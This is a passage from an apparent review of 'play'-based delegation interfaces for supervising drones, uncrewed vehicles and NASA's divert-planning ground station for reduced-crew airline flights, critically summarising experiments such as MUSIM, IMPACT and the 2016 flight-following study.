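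A one-day experiment cannot show the effects of skill loss, because someone who learned to steer the aircraft by hand that morning has had no time to forget. An operator who calls 20 plays a shift for 100 shifts, for example, may not have set a waypoint for weeks, and the experiment cannot show how that person would respond to a situation that no play fits.

Experience could also help, because an operator with months of practice might know each play's weak points well enough to anticipate problems that a beginner could not. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, treated experience with a system and the degree of automation as separate influences on how automated aids affect people. Studies of plays would need to do the same. One way would be to follow two groups of working operators for several months, give only one group regular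 practice at flying by hand, and then present both with a rare event that no play covers. Recording what the operators looked at beforehand would help separate those who had stopped checking from those who noticed the problem but could no longer fly well enough to solve it.

### Two operators sharing a pool of aircraft

The largest published set of results from MUSIM comes from the two-operator study by Fern and colleagues, in which plays were one of three kinds of control. Military drones at the time typically needed two operators each. The researchers wanted to know whether a small team could share a larger number of aircraft and pass them back and forth as needed. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) examines a similar problem, the burden of coordinating several aircraft among several operators.

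Six pairs of young men took part. All of them played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown aircraft or drones. The researchers chose friends or co-workers for each pair because the task depended on communication.

The partners sat at linked control stations and shared three or five aircraft. In each eight-minute mission, one watched a building entrance in a city centre and the other watched a suburban road. Both could see every camera picture, but only one of them could control a given aircraft at a time. Either could request an aircraft from the other, who had to approve the transfer.

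The team had four jobs, listed here in order of priority:

1. Strike any military vehicle that acquired a gun, after confirming it with a second aircraft's camera.
2. Find and track other military vehicles until they stopped.
3. Mark civilian vehicles as friendly.
4. Answer text messages about the mission.

A correct strike earned 50 points, and a strike on the wrong vehicle lost 100. Tracking a military vehicle earned 20 points, answering a message 10 and marking a civilian vehicle 5, with smaller penalties for misses. The composite score was the total as a percentage of the highest possible result.

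Every pair worked under all three kinds of control, in varying order. In the manual condition they steered each aircraft and camera themselves. In the plays condition they could call Surveillance, Route Recon and Prosecute Target. The third condition, also called "tools", had nothing to do with the step-by-step controls of the 2009 study. It gave people three aids for managing cameras:

- "Line of Sight" drew a line from each aircraft to the spot its camera was viewing. An extra function, "castling", previewed whether other aircraft could see the same spot.
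- "Maintain" adjusted the zoom so that a camera covered the same area of ground as its aircraft moved.
- "Coupling" linked two or more aircraft so that their cameras pointed at the same place.

Fern and colleagues expected both plays and tools to beat manual control. They thought plays would help with the tasks they suited, while tools would help more generally.

| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
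|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of strikes | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to strike in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Composite score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays clearly beat tools on the composite score, but the difference between plays and manual control was less than five percentage points and was not statistically significant, even on a lenient test that does not correct for multiple comparisons. Strike accuracy also did not differ significantly between plays and manual control, and the type of control did not significantly affect how accurately people tracked military vehicles.

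With plays, people marked more civilian vehicles correctly, answered messages faster and struck targets in the city in about half the time they needed under manual control. Buildings and other traffic made it hard to find a target there with a second aircraft, and Fern and colleagues think that plays helped by sharing information about where the first camera was pointing. On the open road, time to strike did not differ significantly among the three conditions.

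The report's abstract goes further than these results. It states that plays showed "better performance overall", with higher accuracy and the highest composite score compared with both alternatives. The ranking is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the study had shown plays to be better than manual control overall. The discussion section is more careful about the composite score and groups plays and manual control together at the top. (It also gives the strike accuracy with plays as 56%, which is the manual figure.)

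Fern and colleagues point out that the composite score ignores speed, and that including it would have favoured plays. That is a fair point about strikes in the city, where a delay could let a target escape. But participants could see the scoring rules at their stations throughout, and those rules did not directly reward speed.

Six pairs are also too few to rule out a modest overall benefit. The analysis accounted for differences between individual participants but did not treat each pair as a unit, even though partners shared aircraft and one person's decisions affected what the other could do. The 12 participants therefore provide less independent evidence than 12 people working separately would.

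### No difference in rated workload

Workload ratings did not differ significantly with the kind of control, the number of aircraft or the area being watched. They averaged around the middle of the NASA-TLX scale in every condition. The result for plays was weaker than in 2009, when people with plays reported lower workload.

Fern and colleagues nevertheless suggest that plays may have left people with spare attention, because people using them marked more civilian vehicles and replied to messages faster. However, people answered significantly more messages under manual control. The researchers suggest that manual control may have made people look around the whole screen more often, or that plays and tools may have drawn their attention so strongly to the camera pictures that they overlooked messages. The difference was less than one message out of six per mission, so it is a small warning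 sign at most.

Having five aircraft instead of three raised the composite score from 55% to 62%, but did not significantly change how the three kinds of control compared. The composite scores therefore support neither the expectation that plays matter more when there are more aircraft to steer nor the pattern in RoboFlag, where the benefit of flexible control disappeared with the larger team. However, the increase from three aircraft to five was small, and two people shared the work.

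### Specific plays and general tools

People with tools struck targets far less accurately than people with no aids. This result matters for situations that no play fits, because a tool such as Coupling isn't tied to one type of mission and could in principle help with a task that nobody foresaw.

Participants did not seem to dislike the tools. On average, they rated tools and plays equally useful for the mission, at 6.75 out of 7, and about equally easy to use. However, they rated Castling and Maintain low for usefulness, and many felt that the tools had made their strikes worse. One participant preferred plays for setting up surveillance but found Coupling more useful for strikes. Overall ratings would have been a poor guide to which aid to install, because they were about the same for two conditions whose composite scores differed by almost 19 points.

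Fern and colleagues think that people needed more time to learn when each tool was worth using. Anyone who has to watch a road can see what a play called Route Recon is for, but someone using Coupling first has to work out a strategy. Participants had about an hour of general practice missions, then a briefing and two practice missions for each kind of control. Experienced crews might have made much better use of the tools. For beginners, at least, general-purpose tools were not a ready substitute for a suitable play.

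The study's three plays matched the three most important parts of the mission (watching an entrance, watching a road and striking a target), so it did not test what happens when plays fit badly. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit was "directly linked to the suitability of the available plays". They expect plays to be most useful where crews carry out similar tasks regularly, because designers then know what to automate. Where tasks change often, they think that a small set of plays is unlikely to match what crews need, and that crews will need an easy way to modify them.

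## Larger play libraries for mixed teams of vehicles, 2012 to 2026

A larger play library covers more kinds of work but is harder to use. Someone defending a military base might have to send an aircraft to look at a building, a boat to meet an unknown vessel and a ground vehicle to a gate within a few minutes. The operator has to find the right play for each job and remember what it does. The software has to identify which vehicles can carry it out, since a boat can't search a road.

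### From the joystick to a spoken play

The US Air Force Research Laboratory first worked on how an operator moves between plays and manual control. Its FLEX-IT interface (Flexible Levels of Execution – Interface Technologies) offered several levels of control, from flying an aircraft with stick and throttle to speaking the name of a play and having the software plan a series of automated tasks. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report favourable ratings and comments from 19 drone operators after sessions with storyboards and a demonstration.

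One level in between was called the "noodle". The operator used the stick to bend a line extending from the aircraft's symbol on the map, and the aircraft flew along that line. Drawing a path typically took less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimate that the noodle would save about 90% of the attention needed to fly the same path by hand, though the estimate seems to leave out time spent checking on the aircraft afterwards. A control like this could be useful when no play fits, because the operator could redirect one aircraft without neglecting the others for long.

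Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, including Miller, extended the delegation concept to several aircraft in *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (2013). Pilots and video-game players tried the multi-aircraft interface for 90 minutes. The results were promising, but it still needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

The laboratory also compared adaptable with adaptive automation directly, which Parasuraman's drone experiment had not done. In the adaptable trials, participants could change the level of automation for an image-analysis task whenever they liked. In the adaptive trials, software changed it according to their performance. When participants chose the level themselves, they did slightly better on a separate task of noticing changes but took slightly longer to analyse images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing the level keeps people alert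 but also takes effort. Both differences were small, so neither approach had a clear overall advantage.

### Calling a play in IMPACT

The laboratory then led work on a larger system called IMPACT, which put one person in charge of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats defending a simulated base. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues report that it helped one operator manage a dozen simulated vehicles (*Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, 2017).

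In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022) describe an operator who calls a play for air surveillance of a building. One program recommends an aircraft, based on travel time, fuel and other factors. Another plans a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third monitors progress and warns the operator if the aircraft will be late. The operator has to supply only the play and the location, but can add requirements, such as which sensor to use. The operator can also enter information the software may lack, such as poor visibility, which could change the choice of vehicle.

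*Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) describes how IMPACT could also present several courses of action. Suppose one aircraft could reach the building in three minutes but would soon have to refuel, while another would take five minutes but could stay for an hour. An operator who sees both plans can decide whether speed or endurance matters more. Layton and colleagues had suggested giving flight planners a similar choice, and the risk they saw in it applies here too.

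In the main experiment on IMPACT, eight people with military experience each completed four one-hour missions with 12 vehicles, two using IMPACT and two using a control station without plays. With IMPACT, they performed better on several measures, needed significantly fewer mouse clicks and rated the system as more usable. But IMPACT also had new displays, a task list and software that answered questions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from plays.

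### Finding and naming the right play

IMPACT's library grew from 13 plays for six vehicles in an early experiment to 25 plays for twelve vehicles in the main one. The designers gave operators several ways to find a play:

- **Icons.** A symbol inside a circle showed the type of target: a plus sign for a point, a line for a road or a square for an area. Marks on the circle showed which kinds of vehicle would take part.
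- **The map.** Clicking on a place or vehicle opened a ring-shaped menu that contained only the relevant plays. Clicking on a boat, for example, brought up no plays for ground vehicles.
- **A task list.** When a message reported an unidentified boat, the software listed the steps in the base's checklist for that event, with buttons that opened the corresponding plays.
- **Speech.** The operator could press a pedal and say the name of the play and the location.

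Operators called 388 plays in the main experiment, three by voice and none by touch. They called the rest with the mouse, most often through the menu on the map. With that menu, they did not have to search the whole library, because they had already shown the software where they wanted something done.

Speech did badly partly because the software got about 23% of words wrong, even when people used phrases it was built to accept. The designers had expanded its vocabulary from 84 words to 322 so that operators could phrase commands more naturally. Better speech recognition would fix these errors, but not the delays that occurred when two operators called plays by voice and did not confirm them straight away. Those calls took an average of 14 minutes to complete.

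Despite the errors, operators often chose speech for questions, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. A spoken question can replace a search through several displays, whereas calling a play on the map takes only a click or two.

An operator running several plays also has to remember the purpose of each. Frost and colleagues describe a study of IMPACT's task list in which 12 people worked with a human teammate and 12 with an automated one. Participants rated the list above 4 out of 5 on average for its look, icons, priorities and clarity about the next step, but wanted it to show more clearly which plays belonged to which task. The designers then gave each task and its plays the same colour, though they had not yet tested the change. Colours may also become hard to tell apart if many tasks are open at once.

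### Keeping the library current

Before building IMPACT's interfaces, its designers studied how base-defence experts and drone operators worked. Their findings can go out of date when the base buys a new vehicle or changes a procedure. Adding a play to a system like IMPACT means giving it an icon and spoken phrases, recording which vehicles can perform it, and linking it to the right checklists. If designers forget to link the checklists, operators who rely on the task list may never find the play, or may keep calling an older one.

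Operators could also build their own plays in IMPACT, with little help from the automation. This helps when the library lacks a play they need, but it could eventually fill the library with near-duplicates. For example, two operators might build slightly different plays called "Check Gate", and a third would have to know which one kept the aircraft outside the fence. Someone would need to decide which plays to share, rename or delete.

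Agreeing on names could be even harder when several countries share a system. In 2018, an allied version of IMPACT was due for a trial in Australia. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay*, it combined technology from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand and let one operator control several vehicles. Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, took part in the exercise, where the five countries planned to demonstrate command of a mixed fleet.

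### Audibles: changing a play while it runs

In American football, an audible is a change of play that the quarterback calls out just before the action starts. In *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues (2020) use the word for a change to a play that robots are already carrying out.

Participants directed ten drones and a rescue vehicle in a simulated town as a wildfire approached. The five plays for drones were to watch the fire, search an area, broadcast a warning, follow a resident and guide a resident to safety. When an operator called a search, the drones divided the area among themselves. If the operator then pulled one drone out to guide someone to safety, the others adjusted their paths to cover its share, so the operator did not have to plan the search again.

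Participants gave their orders aloud to an animated "spokesperson" for the drones. The software could not yet understand speech, so two people in another room listened, entered the commands and chose the spokesperson's replies. Human listeners can often make sense of an unclear order, so fully automated audibles might not work as smoothly.

The 29 participants who completed both trials saved an average of 2.1 of the five residents or groups of residents in the first trial and 3.0 in the second. This shows that people improved with practice, but not that audibles helped, because everyone could use them in both trials. The experimenters noted that participants who tried to control drones individually were too slow and saved few residents. Very detailed search instructions also worked less well than letting the drones divide the area. Participants who asked the spokesperson for advice generally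 did better, though more capable participants may also have been more likely to ask.

Chaffey and colleagues suggest that software could also help expand the library. Simulated robots could practise against one another, with rewards for good results, until they found an effective new play. People would still have to name that play and learn what it might do.

### German fighter pilots and their unmanned aircraft

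Changing one aircraft's job can disrupt the work of others. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested software that handles such disruptions. Eight experienced German Air Force pilots directed unmanned combat aircraft from a simulated fighter cockpit. The planning software helped them fit new tasks into the schedule in two missions, and they did this by hand in two others.

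To assign a task, the pilot first selected a target on the map. The menu then offered only actions that suited the target and the type of mission, much like IMPACT's map menu. With the planner, the pilot could choose how closely to specify the assignment:

- leave the choice of aircraft and timing to the planner
- choose the aircraft
- choose a place in that aircraft's list of tasks
- set an exact start time

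Suppose one aircraft must photograph a missile site before another attacks it. If the pilot gives the first aircraft an extra task, the planner automatically delays both the photographs and the attack. A pilot planning by hand has to notice that the attack depends on the photographs and change both times.

Pilots could also delegate a "team task", which works like a play for several aircraft. The planner divided it into jobs and assigned them.

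Heilemann and colleagues found that pilots delegated tasks 0.9 seconds faster on average with the planner, excluding delegations that took more than 20 seconds. Far more of these slow delegations came from manual planning, so the average probably understates the benefit. Most of the slow delegations involved tasks that affected others in the schedule, where the planner should help most. When the researchers analysed such tasks separately, pilots were again significantly faster with the planner.

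Pilots used team tasks in 81% of the situations that called for several aircraft to work together. Using them was 9.5 seconds faster on average than assigning the jobs separately. But the pilots chose when to use team tasks, so they may have used them in situations that were easier to plan anyway.

The planner assigned 105 jobs through team tasks, and pilots later reassigned nine of them. In all nine cases, the planner had given the job to the pilot's own fighter, and the pilot didn't want it. A standing prohibition, one of Miller's five forms of delegation, could have prevented these reassignments.

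Pilots took about 20 seconds to correct planning errors when they used the planner, which flagged conflicts, and about 180 seconds when they planned by hand. The researchers had expected pilots to find and correct errors faster when planning by hand. But there were only five errors in total, too few to support a firm conclusion.

Each pilot also flew six full missions with the planner and different combinations of aircraft. All of them managed the missions, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. They trusted the unmanned aircraft and spent little time monitoring them. Heilemann and colleagues count this trust in the system's favour, but it could also be a sign of complacency. The researchers recommend adding failures to future tests and warn that delegating may take too long in some urgent situations, even with a planner.

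These missions resemble a pilot directing uncrewed companion aircraft, but they took place in a simulator designed around future aircraft. Heilemann and colleagues also cite a real flight campaign in which Airbus guided five target drones from a command aircraft. Neither example shows whether pilots who direct companion aircraft today call plays. That depends on what their commands do. An order to search an area and report back could be a play, but an order to hold a place in formation is closer to an autopilot mode.

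### Tasks, goals or a mixture at sea

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, September 2026) compared ways to delegate work to a fleet of uncrewed boats. With task delegation, the software proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. With goal delegation, the operator set goals, and the software created tasks and started on the best one. The operator could intervene only after that task had begun.

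Two naval experts tried both interfaces in a scenario that grew from a minor concern into an acute threat. Neither interface was clearly better throughout. The researchers then combined the two in a design where software gathers and interprets information largely by itself but proposes a ranked list of actions to the operator. It can carry out routine manoeuvres on its own but needs approval for dangerous ones. Two more experts evaluated this version and also preferred different amounts of automation at different stages of a decision.

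The paper's abstract says the evaluation "confirmed" that mixed designs best reflect real conditions. Four experts' opinions are weak evidence for this, and the conclusion says the claims for the mixture still need fuller evaluation. The framework also includes "play delegation", a level between tasks and goals in which software selects a predefined play and the operator has limited time to veto it. The researchers did not test that level, so the study does not show how delegating plays compares with delegating tasks or goals.

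Van Tuijn and colleagues warn that a mixture could leave operators unsure who is in control. The Air Force laboratory had already found some evidence of this problem in drone simulations where people assigned tasks to aircraft and then adjusted the routes. Ruff and Calhoun report that participants completed both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not.

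The rule for dangerous actions could be especially confusing. In the detailed design, the boats may proceed when the operator approves or a visible countdown runs out, so an operator too busy to respond could authorise a dangerous action by doing nothing.

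## NASA's ground station: plays for a dispatcher with 30 aircraft

In the drone simulators, calling a play set vehicles moving. But at NASA's Ames Research Center, a person on the ground called a play to find a new airport for an airliner in trouble, while a pilot on board still flew the aircraft.

### Flying with one pilot

Reduced-crew operations are airline flights with fewer pilots on the flight deck than today. *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, by Matessa, Strybel and colleagues, presents them as the next step in a long decline in crew size. Airliners of the 1950s typically had five people in the cockpit, and better equipment later replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. US rules still require at least two pilots on most airline flights. In 2012 NASA began to study whether one pilot could be enough, which might save money and ease a possible pilot shortage.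 The captain would get more help from cockpit automation and from the ground. A dispatcher, who today serves around 20 aircraft, would take on some of the work that two pilots now share, such as planning a new route. If a problem needed more attention than the dispatcher could spare, or if the captain fell ill, a ground pilot with remote access to the controls would look after that one flight.

Before it turned to plays, NASA tested parts of this concept in four experiments, which Battiste, Lachter and colleagues review in *Human-Automation Teaming*. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and in separate rooms. When apart, pilots were often unsure what their partner was doing. The second, with 18 crews, added a ground station with a tool that suggested airports for a diversion. In the third, pilots on the ground took over support for a troubled flight, and did equally well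 whether or not they had followed it beforehand. In the fourth, five dispatchers and five pilots monitored a whole fleet, with software to alert them to problems. People liked the automation but could not tell why it recommended a particular airport. Walter Johnson, in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* (2015), reports that nearly all the pilots in the third experiment liked having the tool, and that most wanted to see more of its reasoning. A participant in the fourth was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and so relied more on personal judgement.

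NASA's response was human-autonomy teaming, which means designing automation to coordinate with people as a team member would. The researchers adapted three principles from airline crews' teamwork training. The automation should show its reasons, the person and the automation should exchange information about goals, and the person should direct the work. The researchers used plays to apply the third principle.

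### How the divert planner ranks airports

The tool that suggested airports began as the Emergency Landing Planner, a cockpit aid for aircraft with fires, damage or failed controls. *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) describes how the planner searched for a path to every runway within 150 miles, treating bad weather and terrain as obstacles, and estimated the risk of each path. This took less than ten seconds.

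The planner estimated risk by multiplying probabilities of success. For one leg of a route, the formula was

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S)^D

Here P(stable) is the chance of getting safely through one nautical mile of steady flight, and P(weather) is the corresponding chance for light weather. D and S appear to be the length of the leg and the severity of the weather. If the two chances were 0.9999 and 0.9995 (invented figures), a leg of 100 nautical miles would have a 99% chance of success in clear air (S = 0), 94% in light weather (S = 1) and 90% in weather twice as severe (S = 2). The planner multiplied the results for all the legs. It made similar estimates for the approach, from cloud ceiling and visibility, and for the runway, from features such as its length, surface and crosswind. In a 2010 test, five teams of pilots made decisions in bad weather much faster with the planner,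 and their decisions were somewhat better.

A single measure of risk works well for an aircraft on fire, but it is less helpful for choosing among several safe airports when the flight needs a nearby hospital or a mechanic on duty. From 2013, NASA extended the planner to account for medical care, maintenance, passenger facilities and connecting flights. The extended version, called the divert planner (officially the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner), rates each airport on several factors and combines the ratings into a weighted score. The right weights depend on the problem, since a heart attack makes medical care urgent and failed anti-skid brakes make a long runway more important. Calling a play sets the weights for one kind of problem.

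### From the alert to the new route

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes the station that NASA built around this planner. A list of up to 30 aircraft is in the middle. The operator does not have to watch them all, because software raises an alert if a flight leaves its cleared path, has dangerous weather ahead or develops a fault. It also alerts the operator if the destination airport closes or a pilot fails to acknowledge a cockpit warning. Red marks a problem that needs immediate attention, amber one that can wait, and green an advisory message. The alert also shows whether the operator has to act or someone else is responsible.

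A pilot's radio call can also start the process. If a pilot reports a seriously ill passenger and the aircraft needs to land early, the operator chooses "Medical Emergency" from a menu of 13 plays. The designers wrote the plays for events in the simulation's script, which included a lavatory fire, an open cargo door, a failed weather radar and bad weather at the destination.

Choosing the play starts the planner with preset weights, which in this case favour medical care and an early arrival. It also opens a checklist that shows the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue.

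The planner then ranks the airports and shows the values behind the ranking in a table below. Pilots had found an earlier display of numerical scores misleading, so the table gives distances in nautical miles and describes other factors in words. In Brandt and colleagues' example, Cheyenne came first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was farther from the runway.

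Each weight has a slider, so an operator who cares more about landing quickly can raise the weight for arrival time and rerun the planner. The operator can also ask for a rating of an airport that the planner did not suggest. When operator and pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the aircraft by data link, and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. The operator then decides whether the flight still needs close attention or can go back to green.

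These plays differ from Route Recon, which specified a way of filming a road. A dispatcher who calls Medical Emergency is mainly stating what matters most in choosing an airport, so the play is close to what Miller called a policy. NASA's plays paired a set of priorities with a list of steps, which made them a small-scale version of the combination of plays and policies that Miller had wanted.

### How one weight can reverse a ranking

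Suppose the planner compares two airports, Eastfield and Westfield, for a flight with a sick passenger. It scores each airport from 0 to 10 on three factors and combines the scores in a weighted average, which is one simple method. The airports and numbers are invented.

| Factor | Preset weight | Eastfield | Westfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Arrival time | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Passenger services | 2 | 6 | 7 |

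Eastfield's score is (5 × 9 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 6) ÷ 10, or 7.2. Westfield's is (5 × 5 + 3 × 9 + 2 × 7) ÷ 10, or 6.6, so the planner recommends Eastfield.

A doctor on board then says the passenger needs to land as soon as possible, so the operator raises the weight for arrival time from 3 to 6. The weights now add up to 13. Eastfield scores 87 ÷ 13, or 6.7, and Westfield scores 93 ÷ 13, or 7.2. Westfield moves to the top, although nothing about either airport has changed.

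The order reverses when the weight for arrival time passes 4.5. An operator can therefore try a few settings to see how much a recommendation depends on the weights. The two airports deserve a closer look if a small change reverses their order, but the exact weights matter little if even a large change leaves it the same.

An operator can't use a slider to correct a wrong fact about one airport. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues give the example of a pilot who knows more than the automation about the hospitals near an airport. If Eastfield's trauma centre had closed last month, lowering the weight for medical care would make medical care count for less at every airport on the list. The operator would do better to reject Eastfield and keep the weights. A weighted average can also let a high score on one factor make up for an unacceptable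 score on another, such as a runway that is too short, so the planner could also accept firm limits on factors such as runway length and distance.

### Six people, with and without the new features

NASA tested the station in the summer of 2016. Four dispatchers, with a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots, each with over 10,000 hours of flying, took part one at a time. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant ran two 50-minute scenarios with up to 30 aircraft and about six diversions. They used the full station in one scenario and a reduced version in the other, which had a paper checklist and a ranked list of airports but no table of factors or sliders. Staff played the pilots of the aircraft, and each scripted problem began with an alert on the station or a radio call from one of them.

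Brandt and colleagues collected the participants' opinions. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2017) reports workload ratings taken during the scenarios, timings, and records of where people looked. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the features had no effect.

| Measure | Reduced station | Full station | Probability |
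|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose (1 to 9) | 6.3 | 7.8 | 0.01 |
| Planner's recommendations were acceptable (1 to 9) | 5.3 | 6.7 | 0.12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation (1 to 9) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 0.41 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| Time per change of flight plan | 64 s | 101 s | 0.03 |
| Time looking at the planner | 28 s | 54 s | 0.01 |
| Time looking at displays other than the planner and map | 16 s | 10 s | 0.06 |

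All six preferred the full station. On a scale from 1 (reduced station) to 9 (full station), their ratings averaged 8.7 for situation awareness and 8.3 for both efficiency and lower workload. One said no dispatcher would be comfortable "making a decision without knowing why".

Each change of flight plan took 37 seconds (59%) longer with the full station, which does not match the ratings for efficiency. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers almost five nautical miles in that time. Moving the sliders explains only part of the delay, since reading the reasons for a recommendation also takes time. Even when participants did not move them, they looked at the planner for an average of 42 seconds, compared with 28 on the reduced station, though this difference was not statistically significant.

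The extra time could be useful. In Layton and colleagues' flight-planning experiment, pilots who had to work through the details noticed a risk that others missed. But Strybel and colleagues left open whether the extra time led to better diversions. Greater confidence doesn't show that it did, because people can be confident in a poor choice.

The shorter time on other displays may mean that the table gathered the necessary information in one place. It could instead mean that people checked the planner's advice less against instruments and charts, which would be an early sign of complacency.

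Battiste and colleagues later wrote that both the ratings and the gaze data showed lower workload with the full station. But the difference in ratings was only marginally significant, and looking at the planner for twice as long does not clearly mean less work. Shively (2017), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, more cautiously calls the study a proof of concept that suggested potential advantages and disadvantages.

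### What the plays contributed

The study cannot show how much the plays helped, because participants called plays in both scenarios. The reduced station lacked the electronic checklist that came with each play, the explanations, and the adjustable weights. Any of these features, or the combination, could have raised people's confidence or slowed them down. Separating their effects would require more versions of the station, including one with the table and sliders but no plays, where the operator set every weight from scratch.

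Participants' comments offer some support for the electronic checklist. One said they sometimes forgot the paper version when busy, but not the electronic one. Another wanted both at hand. However, an electronic checklist that opened when an alert arrived might have the same benefit without a play.

The record of slider use is more informative about the plays themselves. Five of the six participants changed the weight for distance when there was a fire in a lavatory. In each of the other events for which Strybel and colleagues list adjustments, at most two participants changed any weights. When nearly everyone changes the same weight, its preset value probably fits the event badly. Designers could use such records to find and repair weak plays.

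### R-HATS and the rule that a person executes

In the 2016 station, the automation could prepare a diversion, but only the operator could carry it out. Battiste and colleagues made this a design principle because they wanted a person to be responsible for the final decision.

The rule causes delays when many flights need help at once. If an airport closed and ten aircraft had to divert, an operator who spent 101 seconds on each would need about 17 minutes. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes R-HATS, a software agent for such situations. When the operator calls a play, R-HATS identifies the tasks the play requires. It can carry out some of them itself "when it is safe and appropriate", including finding diversion options and sending new routes to aircraft.

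The dispatcher still starts the play but may no longer check each route before it goes out, even though US regulations make the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for the safety of the flight. The pilot may still catch a mistake, since in NASA's concept the pilot inspects a new route and air traffic control has to clear it.

NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) shows how software could decide when to act alone. The user sets thresholds in advance for factors such as risk, delay and fuel. The agent compares each possible solution with these thresholds. It then either acts and reports, acts unless the operator objects, offers the operator a choice, or leaves the task to them. These options resemble Miller's levels of authority.

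The agent ranks solutions first by how much authority it has to carry them out, then by the factor the user cares about most. Suppose, with invented thresholds, that it may reroute an aircraft without approval if the delay is under ten minutes and the extra fuel is under 500 kilograms. One route adds nine minutes and 400 kilograms, while another adds two minutes and 600 kilograms. The agent would list the first route above the second even if the user cared most about delay, because the second needs a person's approval. This ranking saves the operator work but may delay passengers by an extra seven minutes.

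Thresholds also depend on the planner's estimates. If those estimates ignored forecast errors, as in the Texas storm case, the agent could rate a dangerous route as low-risk and send it without asking anyone. A person would then be least likely to review a route when the software had overlooked the danger.

NASA's presentation calls these arrangements a path to full autonomy. As the automation improves and people learn how reliable it is, they could widen the thresholds and step in less often without changing the plays' structure.

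### An event outside the 13 plays

Participants in the 2016 study rated the adjustable weights 7.8 out of 9 for improving the automation's ability to handle unusual situations. But the designers had written the plays for the scripted events, so the study did not test a situation they had not foreseen.

Suppose a passenger becomes violent and no play covers it. The operator could call the Medical Emergency play, lower the weight for medical care and raise the weight for arrival time. This would probably produce a sensible list of airports, because weather, fuel and distance matter whatever the reason for landing. The checklist would be much less useful, because it would contain steps for a sick passenger and nothing about asking the police to meet the aircraft.

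When no play was suitable, the operator could still ask the planner to rate a particular airport, read weather reports and charts, and talk to the pilot. The operator could not take over the aircraft, because the station displayed the flight controls for viewing only. In the wider reduced-crew concept, a ground pilot could take over.

Adapting a play in this way requires understanding its goal, and Lachter and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not always do so. They also list features the plays still lacked, including branches for different circumstances, more flexible roles and better ways to suggest alternatives. Because airlines dislike diversions, the researchers also wanted to add support for avoiding them.

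An event can also start within a play and then depart from it. Shively, Brandt and colleagues, in *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, describe a hypothetical flight from San Francisco to Chicago with a thunderstorm ahead. The dispatcher sends a new route, but air traffic control rejects it and requires a six-minute delay. The pilot asks the automation for ways to lose six minutes. Slowing down would save fuel but give the storm time to grow or move. Circling after passing the storm would burn more fuel but make another change of route less likely. A simple checklist that assumed approval would help little here, but a play with branches could include the delay.

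Another of their imaginary cases challenges the rule that only a person executes. A lone pilot approaching Washington disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The dispatcher has no time to choose a play, and cannot agree on a route with a pilot who may be the threat. The onboard software warns the pilot, locks the pilot out of the controls, alerts the dispatcher and corrects the course. The dispatcher could give control back to the pilot afterwards. Shively and colleagues had described their team in terms of who supervises, cooperates with or talks to whom. They concluded from this case that they might also need to specify how much authority each member has.

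## Plays on the flight deck, 2018 to 2026

An airline's dispatcher and captain share responsibility for a flight, and both must agree before it diverts. In NASA's ground station, only the dispatcher could call plays. Battiste and colleagues therefore saw giving the captain the same tools as a clear next step.

### A tablet in the cockpit

For the first test, researchers mounted a tablet on the left wall of a Boeing 737 simulator at the University of Iowa. Staff at California State University, Long Beach, played the dispatcher and the air traffic controller over a network. The 12 participants, two captains and ten first officers, all flew for a major US airline. *Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming in Cockpit Applications* (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, 2018) reports what the pilots looked at and did, and a companion chapter, *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy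 Teaming* (Cover, Reichlen and colleagues), reports their opinions.

Each flight lasted about 15 minutes, and a problem occurred about four minutes in. The severe events included a medical emergency and a fire in a wheel well. In most cases, a button on the tablet turned orange. The pilot acknowledged the alert, opened a page of plays and called one by touch or voice. The divert planner then suggested four airports. The pilot still needed clearance from air traffic control for any change to the flight plan.

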